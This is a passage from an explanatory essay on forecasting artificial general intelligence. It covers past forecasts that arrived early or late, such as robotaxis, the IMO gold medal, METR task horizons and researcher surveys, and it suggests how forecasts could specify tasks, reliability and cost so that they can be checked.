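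It doesn't answer the point about substitutes. If a condition isn't necessary, its probability doesn't belong in the product, even if the estimate is correct. Sanders did address this for war, explaining that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Another commenter, whom Sanders quotes, objected that if the first five steps are complete by 2043, they will probably have been completed shortly before then, leaving little time for anything to derail them afterwards. This seems right if the first five estimates already include the effects of war and regulation. But dropping all five derailment factors would only raise the total to 1.1%.

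Sanders agreed with Christiano that their main disagreement was about how fast AI will improve itself. He also said he would have given higher odds for an easier target, such as AI as smart as humans, and described himself as very optimistic about AI progress. The estimate is therefore a forecast of cheap, nearly complete automation, including manual work, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast of cognitive generality.

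### How earlier forecasts turned out

Self-driving cars are the standard example of a technology that arrived later than forecast. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's service began in June 2025 with a small fleet. Waymo developed a driverless service with a good safety record, so the forecasts were wrong about how soon and how widely driverless cars would be used.

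Brooks has long criticised such forecasts and has made his own. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many readers thought the predictions very pessimistic, but he has concluded that they held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. One prediction still open is that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030.

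His record is better evidence than a reputation for scepticism, because he wrote down the dates in advance. But he scores his own predictions, and many of them say "no earlier than" a given date. Strictly, such a prediction can fail only if the event happens before that date, so it is easier to get right than a median date.

Forecasts about tests on a computer have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

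Within weeks, a model also came close to the year-end forecast of the institute's 2026 panel. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If this horizon also doubles every five months, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026, about three years earlier.

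Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not revise their forecasts in a predictable direction, so three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that they reacted too slowly. But three revisions are not many, and real surprises such as ChatGPT came between surveys. Only about 10% of invited researchers responded to the latest survey, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less.

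Forecasts can be too optimistic about software as well as robots. Radiologists do much of their work at a screen, yet AI has not replaced them as early forecasts suggested. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring them in 2025. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, which was also too early for code in general. By May 2026, though, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own products and systems.

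The distinction between tests and jobs fits these cases better. A model passes a test by getting the answers right. A job, physical or not, also involves handling rare cases, taking responsibility for mistakes and persuading customers. Physical jobs also involve problems such as worn cables and broken glasses, so there are more reasons a forecast about them might be too early.

These examples are also the famous ones, and people tend to remember forecasts that missed badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record on AGI. Good judgement about elections may not carry over, as the superforecasters' 2.3% suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition, which includes the model car, while the Metaculus median is now 2030.

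### Writing a forecast that can be checked

Forecasters have to specify which work they mean by general capability. They should give separate dates for cognitive and physical generality, because the evidence for an early date is much stronger for cognitive generality. Even a forecast about "all computer work" needs a list of tasks or a rule for choosing them, ideally one that lets outsiders choose.

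For physical work, the forecaster also has to specify what "alone" allows. Under the "network plus software" reading, they could limit the system to named robots that anyone can already buy and forbid new parts. Under the "network plus engineering" reading, any robot body would count, but they should specify whether engineers may build a different one for each task. They should also specify whether engineering by AI systems counts, because otherwise both sides could claim to have been right.

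The level of reliability a forecast requires can change its date as much as a missing technology can. Suppose robots succeed at a chore half the time today and their failure rate halves every year. They would reach 90% success in a little over two years, 99% in between five and six, and 99.9% in about nine. Two people who agree about the rate of progress could give dates nine years apart if one means a successful demonstration and the other means a robot that can do the chore unsupervised.

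Cost limits have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper than people, and the Metaculus questions set no limit. If a system costs 100 times as much as a worker and its cost falls tenfold every two years, it meets the institute's limit after 2.6 years and costs the same as the worker after four. For robots, the calculation should include repairs, supervision and speed.

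Forecasts would also be more useful if they gave the date for physical generality as a delay after cognitive generality. Someone who expects AI to master computer work in 2032 and manual work in 2037 believes something quite different about engineering from someone who expects 2045 and 2050, but both expect a five-year delay. If AI masters computer work earlier than either of them expected, they can still keep their estimates of the delay.
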